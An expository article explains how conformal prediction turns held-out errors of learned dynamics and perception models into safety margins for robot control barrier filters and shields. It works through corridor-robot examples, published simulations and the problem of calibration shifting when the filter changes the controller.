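# Conformal error bounds for learned dynamics and perception in safety filters

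## Safety filters, learned models and conformal prediction

A safety filter checks each command a robot's main controller proposes and changes the command if it could lead to an unsafe state. The main controller may be a neural network, a planner or a person with a joystick, because the filter does not depend on how it works. The filter does depend on a model of how the robot moves and an estimate of where the obstacles are, and its mathematical guarantee holds only as far as these are accurate. In many robots, both now come from machine learning, and engineers cannot derive the size of their errors from first principles but can measure it on data held out from training. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses these measurements to bound the next error with a chosen probability, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The filter can then use the bound as a safety margin.

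### A robot approaching a wall

Consider a robot that drives down a corridor towards a wall and must stay at least half a metre away from it. Let x be its distance from the wall in metres and let the command u be its speed towards the wall, so that dx/dt = −u. The function h(x) = x − 0.5 is non-negative exactly where the robot may be. A barrier-based filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

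where γ is a positive decay rate. The permitted rate of approach shrinks as the robot nears the line and reaches zero on it, so h never becomes negative. Here dh/dt = −u, and the condition reduces to u ≤ γ(x − 0.5). Take γ = 1 per second and a main controller that always asks for 1.5 m/s. Three metres from the wall the limit is 2.5 m/s and the command passes unchanged. At 1.5 m the filter cuts it to 1 m/s, and at half a metre to nothing.

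A function h is a control barrier function if, at every safe state, some command within the robot's limits satisfies the inequality. Under mild regularity conditions, a controller that always satisfies the inequality makes the safe set forward invariant, meaning that a robot that starts in the set stays in it. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, derive this from Nagumo's theorem, which in essence requires that the motion never points out of the set at its edge.

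Many commands usually satisfy the barrier condition, and the filter picks the one with the smallest squared difference from the proposed command. For a large class of robots, the command enters the dynamics linearly. The condition is then linear in the command, so the problem is a quadratic program that a small computer can solve at every control cycle. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed this formulation with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. In the corridor, the solution is the smaller of the proposed speed and γ(x − 0.5), so no solver is needed.

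The corridor robot can stop instantly, which is unrealistic. Suppose it brakes at no more than 1 m/s². At 2 m/s it needs 2 m to stop, so when it is 2.4 m from the wall it is still outside the 0.5 m limit but can no longer avoid crossing it. The barrier function must therefore include speed, for instance h = x − 0.5 − v²/2. Wang and colleagues computed the largest possible safe set for a simulated car on a race track and found that it also shrinks away from the track's edge as the car goes faster.

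Another way to check a command is to compute where it could take the robot. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) defines the forward reachable set as all the states the system can occupy at a given time, for any start in a given set and any disturbance in a given class. If the robot starts between 2.4 and 2.6 m from the wall and drives towards it at a commanded 1 m/s, with a possible deviation of up to 0.1 m/s, then after one second it is between 1.3 and 1.7 m away. This interval and those for all earlier times lie entirely beyond half a metre, so the command is safe for that second.

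The filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) allows a command only if it can find a backup plan that begins with that command and ends in a region known to be safe, such as a standstill. Otherwise, it looks for the nearest command that has such a plan, and if it finds none, it follows the plan from the previous step. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead assesses safety in advance for all states. It computes a value function that gives, for each state, the minimum future clearance under the best possible commands. A filter built on this function leaves the controller alone until the value falls to zero, then takes over completely. In principle, this interferes as little as possible, but Wang and colleagues warn that repeated switching at the boundary can make the motion erratic.

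A shield serves the same purpose for a robot with a short list of discrete actions. It maps each state to the set of actions permitted there. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea from earlier work by Bloem and others to agents that learn by trial and error. They compute the shield from a formal safety specification and a coarse, deliberately pessimistic abstraction of the environment. The computation has to look ahead, because a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before anything abnormal is visible.

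Probabilistic shields assign each action a risk, which Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. In the corridor example, the robot moves between half-metre cells, and cell 0 is the forbidden strip beside the wall. The action "forward" moves the robot one cell towards the wall, but with probability 0.1 it skids two cells instead; "stay" always works. Going forward from cell 3 carries no risk, because the robot can stop wherever it lands. From cell 2 the risk is 0.1, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 forbids the move. A shield can either offer the agent only permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. If every action exceeds the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's tool selects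 the least risky one.

### Where learned components enter

All these constructions assume that dx/dt = −u, or its discrete counterpart, is exact. Suppose the floor slopes slightly and the robot rolls towards the wall 0.1 m/s faster than commanded, which the learned model does not include. The filter still enforces u ≤ γh, but the true rate of change is now dh/dt = −u − 0.1. If the controller keeps requesting forward motion, the robot comes to rest where γh = −0.1. With γ = 1 that is 0.4 m from the wall, 0.1 m inside the forbidden strip, although the barrier inequality held on the learned model at every instant.

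In *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025) simulate a car that follows another at 15 m/s. The follower wants to drive at 20 m/s and must keep a gap of at least the distance it travels in one second. Its true drag includes a term in the square of the speed, which the learned model's basis functions lack. Hsu and Tsukamoto ran 30 trajectories from safe starting points. An ordinary barrier filter on the learned model let the follower come too close, but a filter with a conformal margin for the model error kept the required gap over the five-second horizon.

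State estimators introduce a different error. The filter evaluates h at the estimated distance, so if the estimate is 0.2 m too long, the robot can get as close as 0.3 m to the wall before the computed h falls below zero. In *SEO* (2023), a framework for saving energy on vehicles' onboard computers, perception models supply the state estimate at which the filter evaluates its safety function. In a typical filter of this kind, the state is the distance and bearing of an obstacle.

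The filter relies on an object detector to detect a wall. If the detector places the wall too far away, the effect is the same as that of a wrong distance estimate. If it misses the wall, the filter has no h to evaluate and passes every command, and no margin on the distance can prevent this.

Errors in perception and in learned dynamics can both affect shields. Pranger and Könighofer's software needs a translation function that maps each observation to a state of the abstract model, and a perception error there makes the shield permit the actions meant for a different cell. The transition probabilities may also be estimates, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the shield changes as the agent gathers data. In the corridor, if the learned skid probability were 0.04 instead of the true 0.1, the move from cell 2 would fall under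 the threshold and the shield would permit it, though one in ten such moves would end in the forbidden strip.

If the model error is known never to exceed some bound r, a designer can tighten the safety condition by a margin that covers r. No such bound is available for learned components, but conformal prediction supplies a substitute, q, that holds with a stated probability.

### From held-out errors to a bound

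Split conformal prediction begins by dividing the data in two. One part trains the model. The other, the calibration set, contains n examples that training never touched. For each of these the designer computes a score, a single number that summarises the error. For the corridor robot's motion model it could be the absolute difference between the measured speed and the predicted speed. Then:

1. Choose a miscoverage level α, the permitted probability that the next score exceeds the bound.
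2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Compute k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, rounding up, and let q be the k-th smallest score. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.

The next score is at most q with probability at least 1 − α, assuming that the n calibration scores and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

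For the proof, suppose there are no ties among the n calibration scores and the next score. By exchangeability, the next score is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 positions in the sorted list. It lies below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, that is, when its position is k or lower. This has probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k. Because k is rounded up to an integer, the probability can exceed 1 − α, but by less than 1/(n + 1). The proof does not depend on the model or the shape of the error distribution, so a poor model gives a large q but the same probability.

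With n = 200 and α = 0.05, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 190.95, which rounds up to k = 191. The bound is the 191st smallest score, or the tenth largest. If that score is 0.08 m/s, the motion model's next error stays within 0.08 m/s with probability 191/201, or about 0.9502.

The bound is finite only if k ≤ n, which requires (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, or equivalently n ≥ 1/α − 1. The minimum is 19 examples for α = 0.05, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999,999 for α = 10⁻⁶. At the minimum, q is the largest score seen. A small data set therefore cannot give a finite bound when α is very small, however good the model is.

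Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, check the guarantee in simulation. A robot has to come within 0.6 of each of two places, whose positions are measured by noisy sensors. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors, and q is the bound on that score. The robot's path is planned to come within 0.6 − q of each sensed position, so that it comes within 0.6 of each true position whenever the bound holds. The target was for the bound to hold 95% of the time. In 500 repetitions, each with a new calibration set and a new test case, the test score stayed within the bound 96.3% of the time with 100 calibration examples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. With 500 repetitions, chance alone produces deviations of about one percentage point, so these results are consistent with the theory.

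### The coverage of one calibration set

In that experiment the calibration set was new every time. A robot maker typically collects one calibration set, computes one q and installs it in every robot. That particular q covers a fixed fraction of future errors, which may be lower than 95%.

The distribution of the coverage of q over possible calibration sets is known exactly when the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution. Replacing each score with the probability that a new score falls below it makes the scores uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage of q is then the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents this argument. If scores can tie, the coverage stochastically dominates this Beta distribution, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and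 Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes, so the Beta distribution is a pessimistic reference.

For n = 200 and α = 0.05, coverage follows a Beta(191, 10) distribution, with mean 0.950 and standard deviation about 0.015. Roughly 45% of calibration sets give a q whose coverage is below 0.95, most of them only slightly. Large shortfalls are more likely with small calibration sets. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) works out the case of 30 scores and a 90% target, where coverage falls below 85% for about 15% of calibration sets and below 80% for about 4%.

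The ordinary conformal guarantee, called marginal coverage, is therefore an average over calibration sets and future examples. It is also an average over states, so coverage may be below 95% at some distances from the wall.

A designer can require a stronger guarantee, that with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, coverage is at least 1 − α. Dietrich and colleagues call such guarantees "probably approximately correct". With 200 scores, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the Beta distribution implies that the designer must move from the 191st score to the 196th, the fifth largest. The smallest usable calibration set grows from 19 examples to 59.

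A cruder formula is common because it needs no Beta tables. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) credits it to Vovk, who used Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average strays from its expected value. In Lindemann and colleagues' version, the level rises from 1 − α to 1 − α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For the same 200 scores, the new level is 1.04, which exceeds one, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound at these settings requires about 640 scores, so a designer with few runs has good reason to use the Beta calculation.

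### Time steps, rollouts and environments

So far, an "example" has meant whatever produced one score. What we choose as an example matters because the probability 1 − α refers to the next example of the same kind.

If the unit is a time step, the score is the error at one instant. For the corridor robot, the speed error at a randomly drawn instant is then at most q with probability 0.95, in conditions like those of calibration. This does not give the probability that the error stays at or below q for an entire drive. The designer also cannot count 200 consecutive instants from one drive as 200 independent examples, because neighbouring errors are similar and reordering them would change their joint distribution.

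A rollout is one run of the robot under its controller from a starting state over a fixed time. Hsu and Tsukamoto score each rollout by the largest model error along its trajectory. In the car-following example, this gave q = 0.102 for five-second runs at α = 0.05. With probability at least 0.95, the error stays within q throughout the run. These scores are larger than typical errors at single instants, and n = 200 now means 200 separate drives. The remaining 5% covers runs in which the error exceeds q at least once. Not all of these end in a collision, since the error may point away from the wall or occur far from it.

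The unit can also be an environment, such as a room with its walls and furniture. The score might be the largest amount by which the detector overestimates the distance to a wall from any viewpoint in the room. With probability 0.95, the bound then holds throughout a new room drawn from the same population as the calibration rooms. For a robot that operates only in one building, that building is effectively a single draw. Either the bound holds there on every drive, or it fails at some viewpoint every time the robot returns to it, so two hundred drives through one room count as one example.

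## Adding a calibrated model-error margin to a control barrier function

A barrier filter can use the conformal bound on a rollout's largest model error as its margin. To see where the margin enters, write the true dynamics as the learned model f̂ plus an unknown error ε:

dx/dt = f̂(x, u) + ε(x, u).

By the chain rule, the barrier function then changes at the rate

dh/dt = ⟨∇h, f̂(x, u)⟩ + ⟨∇h, ε(x, u)⟩,

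where ∇h is the gradient of h, the vector of its partial derivatives, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The filter can compute the term with f̂ for any command. It cannot compute the term with ε, so it has to allow for the worst value.

### The tightened condition

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality supplies this worst value. The inner product of two vectors is never below minus the product of their lengths, so ⟨∇h, ε⟩ ≥ −‖∇h‖‖ε‖, with equality when the error points in the direction in which h falls fastest. If the length of the error is at most r, the error lowers dh/dt by at most ‖∇h‖r. The filter therefore requires

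⟨∇h, f̂(x, u)⟩ + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖r,

where the ordinary barrier condition has zero on the right.

Together with the expression for dh/dt, this gives dh/dt ≥ −γh + ‖∇h‖(r − ‖ε‖). As long as ‖ε‖ ≤ r, the last term is nonnegative, and the true system satisfies dh/dt ≥ −γh. Then e^(γt)h never decreases, so h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−γt)h(x(0)), and h stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative.

This argument uses ε only at the states and commands that occur during the run. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bound along the run is therefore enough, whereas classical robust designs assume a known bound for every state and command. This matters for learned models because held-out data alone can bound the error along the next run, with a chosen probability, but not the error everywhere.

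For the corridor robot, let x be the position relative to the half-metre line instead of the wall, and let u be the velocity away from the wall. Then h = x, the gradient is 1 and the learned model is dx/dt = u, so the tightened condition becomes u ≥ r − γx. With γ = 1 per second and r = 0.2 m/s, the margin raises the lowest permitted velocity at x = 0.5 m from −0.5 to −0.3 m/s, so the robot must approach more slowly. This limit reaches zero at x = r/γ = 0.2 m. If the model is exact, the robot stops there, 0.2 m from the line.

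On the sloping floor, where the drift is 0.1 m/s towards the wall, the robot now stops 0.1 m short of the line instead of 0.1 m past it. A drift of 0.2 m/s uses up the whole margin, so the robot stops on the line. A drift of 0.25 m/s, which exceeds the bound r, takes it 5 cm past the line. An error slightly above the bound therefore causes at most a small violation, as long as the filter can still find a command.

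A larger γ shortens the standoff. With γ = 4 it is only 5 cm, but the robot is allowed to drive at 1.8 m/s half a metre from the line and has to slow down over a much shorter distance.

### The condition in discrete time

Many learned models predict the next state instead of the derivative, so that x(t+1) = f̂(x(t), u(t)) + ε(x(t), u(t)). The margin then depends on how much h can differ between the predicted state and the true one. Let L_h be a Lipschitz constant of h, a number such that |h(a) − h(b)| ≤ L_h‖a − b‖ for any two states a and b in the relevant region. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the condition

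h(f̂(x, u)) − L_h r ≥ (1 − γ)h(x),

with γ now a fraction between 0 and 1. If the one-step error is at most r, the true next state satisfies h(x(t+1)) ≥ h(f̂(x(t), u(t))) − L_h r ≥ (1 − γ)h(x(t)). By induction, h(x(t)) ≥ (1 − γ)^t h(x(0)), so h stays non-negative.

With a time step of 0.1 s, the corridor example has γ = 0.1 and r = 0.02 m, where r is in metres because the error is now a distance. At x = 0.5 m the condition is 0.5 + 0.1u − 0.02 ≥ 0.45. The lowest permitted velocity is again −0.3 m/s, and the standoff is again 0.2 m.

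The two forms can differ considerably when the gradient varies. For a round obstacle with centre c and radius R, designers often use h = ‖x − c‖² − R², whose gradient has length 2‖x − c‖. At the surface of an obstacle of radius 0.5 m this length is 1, and ten metres from the centre it is 20. A Lipschitz constant for the whole area must therefore be at least 20, and it applies even at the surface, where the gradient has length 1. Using the distance itself, h = ‖x − c‖ − R, avoids the problem because its gradient has length 1 everywhere outside the obstacle. The discrete condition also checks only the sampled instants, not the motion between them. If h is nonlinear, the condition is in general no longer linear in the command, and the filter's optimisation is no longer a quadratic program.

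### Hsu and Tsukamoto's conformal margin

Hsu and Tsukamoto set r in the continuous-time condition to q, the conformal bound on a rollout's largest ‖ε‖ up to the horizon T. They call h a conformally robust control barrier function if every state has a permitted command that satisfies this condition. Their theorem applies to any controller that satisfies the condition everywhere and whose command is locally Lipschitz, which rules out jumps as the state changes. They claim that under such a controller, a rollout that starts in the safe set stays there until time T with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is their symbol for the miscoverage level α.

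With probability at least 1 − δ, the new rollout's score is at most q. Whenever this holds, h stays non-negative by the argument above. The proof assumes that the new rollout is exchangeable with the calibration rollouts, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues dispute because the filter itself changes the trajectories.

The same margin serves for stability, where the aim is to bring the system to a target state. A control Lyapunov function V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and the controller must make it fall at a given rate c. Hsu and Tsukamoto tighten its condition to

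⟨∇V, f̂(x, u)⟩ + cV(x) + ‖∇V(x)‖q ≤ 0.

They conclude that V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−ct)V(x(0)) up to time T, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

The condition can force the command to jump at the target, which violates the theorem's continuity requirement. For the one-dimensional model dx/dt = u with V = x², the condition requires u ≤ −q − cx/2 when x is positive and u ≥ q + c|x|/2 when x is negative, so the command must jump by at least 2q as x passes through zero. Hsu and Tsukamoto prove continuity only where the command affects V, which excludes the target because ∇V is zero there. In practice a designer would stop enforcing the condition close to the target and accept a guarantee of reaching its neighbourhood. Barrier functions usually avoid this problem because their gradient is not zero at the edge of the safe set.

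### Derivative errors from sampled data

Computing the score requires the true derivative dx/dt at every instant of the calibration runs. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume that the data contain these values without noise. In a simulation, the true equations provide them. A real robot usually records positions at intervals, so an engineer has to estimate the derivative, most simply by dividing the change in position by the time step.

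This estimate amplifies noise. If each position is accurate to 1 mm and the time step is 10 ms, the velocity can be wrong by 2 mm per 10 ms, or 0.2 m/s, which is as large as the entire margin in the corridor example. A step of 0.1 s reduces the error from noise to 0.02 m/s, but the estimate is then an average over a longer interval. At an acceleration of 1 m/s², that average differs from the velocity at the start of the interval by 0.05 m/s. Noise tends to inflate the scores, which makes the filter more cautious. Heavy smoothing is more dangerous because it can hide brief errors and make q too small. The discrete-time condition needs no derivative, because its error is the difference between the measured next state and the predicted one.

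Sampling can also miss the error's peak. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues correct for this with a bound L on how fast ‖ε‖ can change. The true maximum is at most the largest sampled error plus LΔt, where Δt is the time step. If ‖ε‖ changes by no more than 0.5 m/s per second, a step of 10 ms adds 0.005 m/s to each score. The correction is small, but L is an assumption. In their formula, it depends on how strongly the error varies with state and command and on how fast the true system can move. The calibration samples alone do not guarantee a bound on either.

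### Four simulated problems

Hsu and Tsukamoto tested the method on four standard control problems. They fitted each model with SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which expresses each derivative as a weighted sum of a few functions chosen from a list. In all four problems, no weighted sum of the listed functions matches the true equations exactly.

| Problem | Function | Limitation of the learned model | T | δ | q |
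|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Lyapunov, quadratic | Polynomials up to degree five in place of a sine | 5 s | 0.10 | 0.196 |
| Car following | Barrier, chosen by hand | No drag term in the square of the speed | 5 s | 0.05 | 0.102 |
| Car steering round an obstacle | Barrier, neural network | Cubic in the heading in place of sine and cosine | 10 s | 0.10 | 0.554 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Lyapunov, neural network | No quotients of trigonometric terms | 5 s | 0.05 | 0.144 |

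The pendulum was a 1 m rod with a mass of 1 kg. Its 30 runs started from random states with V = 1.3, and V had to decay exponentially at a rate of c = 0.5 per second, to about 0.11 after five seconds. Only the controller with the margin met this requirement. The 100 runs for the cart and pole started at V = 0.15 with c = 1, and again only the controller with the margin kept V within the permitted value.

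In the car-following problem, the barrier function is h = z − v, where z is the gap in metres and v is the follower's speed multiplied by a look-ahead time of one second. Its gradient has length √2, so the margin is √2 × 0.102, or about 0.144. With the chosen γ of 2 per second, this margin makes the follower keep about 7 cm more than the required gap when the model is exact. The extra distance is negligible at 15 m/s, where the required gap is 15 m.

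The steering problem has a much larger margin. The bound is 0.554, more than half the car's constant speed of 1 m/s. The car has to pass a round obstacle of radius 2 m to reach a target 6 m from the obstacle's centre. Hsu and Tsukamoto trained a neural network as the barrier function, using 10,000 sampled states and a penalty for violating the tightened condition. The resulting filter guided the car round the obstacle to the target, whereas a network trained without the margin led to collisions.

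These comparisons show that ignoring the model error is unsafe in all four problems. They are weaker evidence that q is the right size, because they compare it only with having no margin. Hsu and Tsukamoto also do not give the sizes of the calibration sets or count violations. Even if one run in 20 failed on average, all 30 car-following runs would succeed about 21% of the time. The 100 cart-and-pole runs are more informative, because at that failure rate they would all succeed less than 1% of the time.

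Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repeated the pendulum problem with a poorer model that used polynomials only up to degree three. Their margin settled at about 0.53, more than twice the original 0.196. Part of the increase comes from their stricter calibration, and they also changed the controller gains. The controller without a margin failed here too.

### Norm scores and directional scores

The length of the error vector is a pessimistic score, because an error endangers the robot only by lowering h. Suppose the corridor robot slips sideways at up to 0.3 m/s but drifts towards the wall at no more than 0.05 m/s. The length of the error can reach 0.304 m/s, so with γ = 1 a bound on that length would keep the robot about 30 cm from the line when 5 cm would be enough.

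A directional score instead takes the largest value over the rollout of −⟨∇h, ε⟩/‖∇h‖, the component of the error in the direction h decreases fastest. The conformal bound on this score replaces r in the tightened condition, and the proof is unchanged. A component is never longer than the vector, so each rollout's directional score is at most its norm score, and the directional conformal bound is at most the norm bound. Errors that push the robot away from the wall do not increase the directional bound.

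In *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2024) score the barrier condition directly, using the absolute difference between its left-hand side at an approximate state and at the true state. They also show that this score is at most a Lipschitz constant times the distance between the two states. That bound can be loose because the constant, like the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, has to cover the worst direction of error. However, because the direct score is an absolute value, it also counts harmless errors that make the condition look stricter than it is.

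These tighter scores are valid for only one barrier function. If the obstacle's position changes, ∇h changes too, and the designer must recompute the scores. This needs no new runs if the recorded data include the full error vectors, but the designer must know where the obstacle is. A norm bound holds for every barrier function at once. In a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use one r in all 17 barrier conditions. Seventeen separate directional bounds at α = 0.1 would give no useful joint guarantee, since their failure probabilities add up to more than one. To get a useful one, the designer would have to define a single score as the largest directional error over all 17 obstacles. The designer can also compute a norm bound before the barrier function exists. Hsu and Tsukamoto need this because they use q in training their neural networks.

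A compromise is to bound only the part of the model that can be wrong. In the car-following problem, the learned model can represent the position and gap equations exactly, and only the acceleration equation lacks a term. If the fit recovers the position and gap equations, the margin is the acceleration error times |∂h/∂v|, which gives 0.102 instead of 0.144. This bound still works for any barrier function. It also avoids the norm's dependence on the choice of units, which arises because the norm adds errors in metres per second to errors in metres per second squared.

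### When no command satisfies the condition

The filter's quadratic program has a solution only if the best command within the robot's limits satisfies the tightened condition:

max over u of ⟨∇h, f̂(x, u)⟩ + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖r.

At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the corridor robot must be able to back away from the wall at 0.2 m/s or more. A robot that can stop but not reverse has no permitted command within 0.2 m of that edge. Increasing γ narrows this strip, but the robot still has no permitted command at the edge itself.

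Limited braking makes the problem worse. If a robot can brake at no more than 1 m/s², the earlier function h = x − 0.5 − v²/2, where x is the distance from the wall and v is the speed towards it, assumes full braking at the edge of the safe set. That leaves no braking to counter a model error, so any positive r makes the program infeasible there. If the designer assumes braking of only 0.8 m/s² and uses h = x − 0.5 − v²/1.6, the robot has 0.2 m/s² in reserve. With a bound on the acceleration error alone, the program then has a solution throughout the safe set for errors up to 0.2 m/s². With a norm bound on the whole error vector, the program still has no solution at the edge when the robot is nearly stationary, because no acceleration can change h immediately at zero speed.

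Several obstacles can also produce conflicting conditions. Between two lines a distance w apart, the permitted velocities run from r − γx to γ(w − x) − r. This interval is empty if w is less than 2r/γ, which is 0.4 m in the corridor example. In a narrower gap, no command satisfies both conditions, even if the robot could stop there safely. If the calibration set is too small for the chosen α, q is infinite and no command is ever acceptable.

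Filters that plan ahead have the same problem. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) notes that the optimization problem can have no solution from the start, depending on the chosen set of tolerated model errors, and recommends changing how the constraints are tightened or improving the model. For a barrier filter, a designer can also accept a larger α or use a narrower score.

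Another option is to let the program violate the condition, with a penalty on the violation. Hsu and Tsukamoto analyse this case by computing a second conformal bound, ρ, on the largest violation over a rollout. When both bounds hold, h is at least e^(−γt)h(x(0)) − ρ(1 − e^(−γt))/γ. If each bound fails with probability 0.1, the paper gives the probability that both hold as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, assuming independence. An extended version instead uses 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.80, which does not require independence.

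With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.05 m/s, the corridor robot may cross the line by up to 5 cm. The extended version restores the safety guarantee by requiring the lower bound on h to stay non-negative until time T. For T = 5 s, the robot must start at least 7.4 m from the line. Moving the line 5 cm further from the wall restricts the robot far less, provided that the bound on the violations also holds for the shifted barrier.

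## When the filter changes the data it was calibrated on

Hsu and Tsukamoto's margin comes from runs under one controller, but the filter that uses the margin is a different controller. It takes the robot through other states with other commands, where the model error may be larger than in the calibration runs. A change in the error distribution caused by a change of controller is called policy-induced shift. If the engineer recalibrates on runs under the filter, the margin changes, which changes the controller again, and with it the states, the commands and the errors that determine the margin.

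Suppose the corridor robot's wheels slip under hard braking, and the learned model does not include this slip. If a cautious driver collects the calibration runs, the errors are small and so is the margin. Later the main controller drives fast towards the line, the filter brakes hard, and the wheels slip by more than the margin allows. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) describes the same problem for world models, which are learned simulators of an environment. Even if the model stays fixed, its calibration depends on which policy chooses the actions.

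The exchangeability assumed in Hsu and Tsukamoto's theorem would hold if the same controller produced both the calibration rollouts and the new one. But that controller would have to satisfy the barrier condition with margin q during calibration, and the engineer learns q only from the calibration rollouts.

### A margin that makes a safe system unsafe

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the theorem's conclusion fails completely. The learned model is dx/dt = u, the true dynamics are dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, and the safe set is x ≥ 0. Each run starts at a point drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and lasts T = 2. The model predicts that a positive command moves the system away from the boundary at x = 0, but such a command actually moves the system towards it.

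The calibration controller always applies u = −0.3. The true system moves away from the line, with x(t) = (1 + x(0))e^(0.3t) − 1, so every calibration run is safe. The model error, −(2 + x)u, has size 0.3(2 + x), which is largest at the end of the run. The score is therefore 0.3(1 + (1 + x(0))e^0.6), which is uniformly distributed between 0.85 and 1.39. For α = 0.1, unlimited calibration data would give the bound r = 1.34, the exact 90% quantile of the score.

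With γ = 0.5, the filter now requires u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. The command −0.3 violates this everywhere between 0 and 1, so the filter replaces it with the positive command 1.34 − 0.5x. The true system then moves towards the line at a speed of at least 1.34. Even from x = 1 it crosses the line after about 0.63 time units, so every run becomes unsafe. The error is at least 2.5 at the start of each run, while no calibration score exceeded 1.39.

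Recalibrating does not help, because for any margin r above 1, the error at the start is at least 2(r − 0.5), which is larger than r. The margin itself causes the violation. Without it, the filter would have kept the system safe, because it would have required only u ≥ −0.5x and left the command negative at every positive x.

The example is artificial, since an engineer would notice that the system moves the opposite way from the prediction, with errors at least twice the commanded speed. It still refutes the general claim, and it relies on errors growing with the size of the command, which is common in real systems.

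### A budget for the change of controller

The remedy comes from adversarially robust conformal prediction, developed for classifiers whose inputs an attacker may alter slightly. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains that the original method raises the conformal threshold from τ to τ + M, where M bounds how much the attack can change the score. The method obtains M by smoothing the score with Gaussian noise. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), later work found the method's formal guarantee invalid. The version for controllers does not use smoothing and has its own short proof.

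Suppose two runs start from the same initial state, one under the old controller and one under the new. The dynamics are deterministic, so the initial state fixes both scores, s for the old controller and s̃ for the new one. If changing the controller raises the score by at most M from any initial state, then s̃ ≤ s + M. With probability at least 1 − α, s ≤ q and therefore s̃ ≤ q + M. The engineer doesn't have to carry out the paired runs, because a deployment run's initial state comes from the same distribution, and its score therefore has the same distribution as s̃.

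Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the Hoeffding correction so that this holds, with confidence 1 − δ, for the calibration set actually drawn. For 200 runs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the correction makes q the 198th smallest score instead of the 181st.

### How sensitive the error is to the controller

To compute M, they multiply the largest difference between the old and new commands at any relevant state by a constant β_T:

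β_T = L_εu + (L_εx + L_εu L_π)(L_u/Λ)(e^(ΛT) − 1), with Λ = L_x + L_u L_π.

Each L is a Lipschitz constant. L_x and L_u bound how fast the true dynamics vary with state and command, L_εx and L_εu do the same for the model error, and L_π bounds how fast the controller's command varies with the state. The first term covers the direct effect of a different command at the same state. The second covers the indirect effect of different commands leading to different states, where the error and the next command also differ. The gap between the two runs can grow exponentially at rate Λ.

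If we restrict the counterexample to states between 0 and 1 and commands up to 1.34, then L_x and L_εx are 1.34, L_u is 2, L_εu is 3 and L_π is 0.5, which gives Λ = 2.34. The constant β_T is about 26 for T = 1, 260 for T = 2 and 28,000 for T = 4. The true values are larger because the runs leave this range of states.

### Updating the margin

The new margin r′ must be at least q + M, but M depends on the new controller, which depends on r′. The implicit rule sets r′ to the smallest value that satisfies this inequality. Finding that value is a search over a single number, but each trial requires comparing the old and new commands over all relevant states.

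The explicit rule avoids the search. If changing the margin by one unit changes the command by at most L_U, then the score changes by at most κ = β_T L_U. It is enough that

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where r is the current margin and q the bound from runs under it. If q is below r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ). With r = 2, q = 1 and κ = 0.5 this gives 1.33, so the margin shrinks only part of the way to q. If q is above r, the solution is r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ). With r = 1, q = 1.2 and κ = 0.5, the margin has to grow to 1.4, because growing it can itself raise the error.

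The second formula requires κ < 1. Otherwise the error may grow as fast as the margin, and no margin may be large enough to cover it. In the counterexample, the command changes one for one with the margin, so κ equals β_T, about 260. The explicit rule therefore has no solution when q exceeds r, which is correct because larger margins make things worse in this system.

The proof uses the condition κ < 1/3 to show convergence. When κ is below 1, at most one margin r* equals the (1 − α) quantile of the errors it produces. Apart from the error in estimating the quantile, each update multiplies the distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below one exactly when κ < 1/3. If the quantile estimate is always within C of the truth, the margin eventually stays within C/(1 − 3κ) of r*, which is 10C for κ = 0.3.

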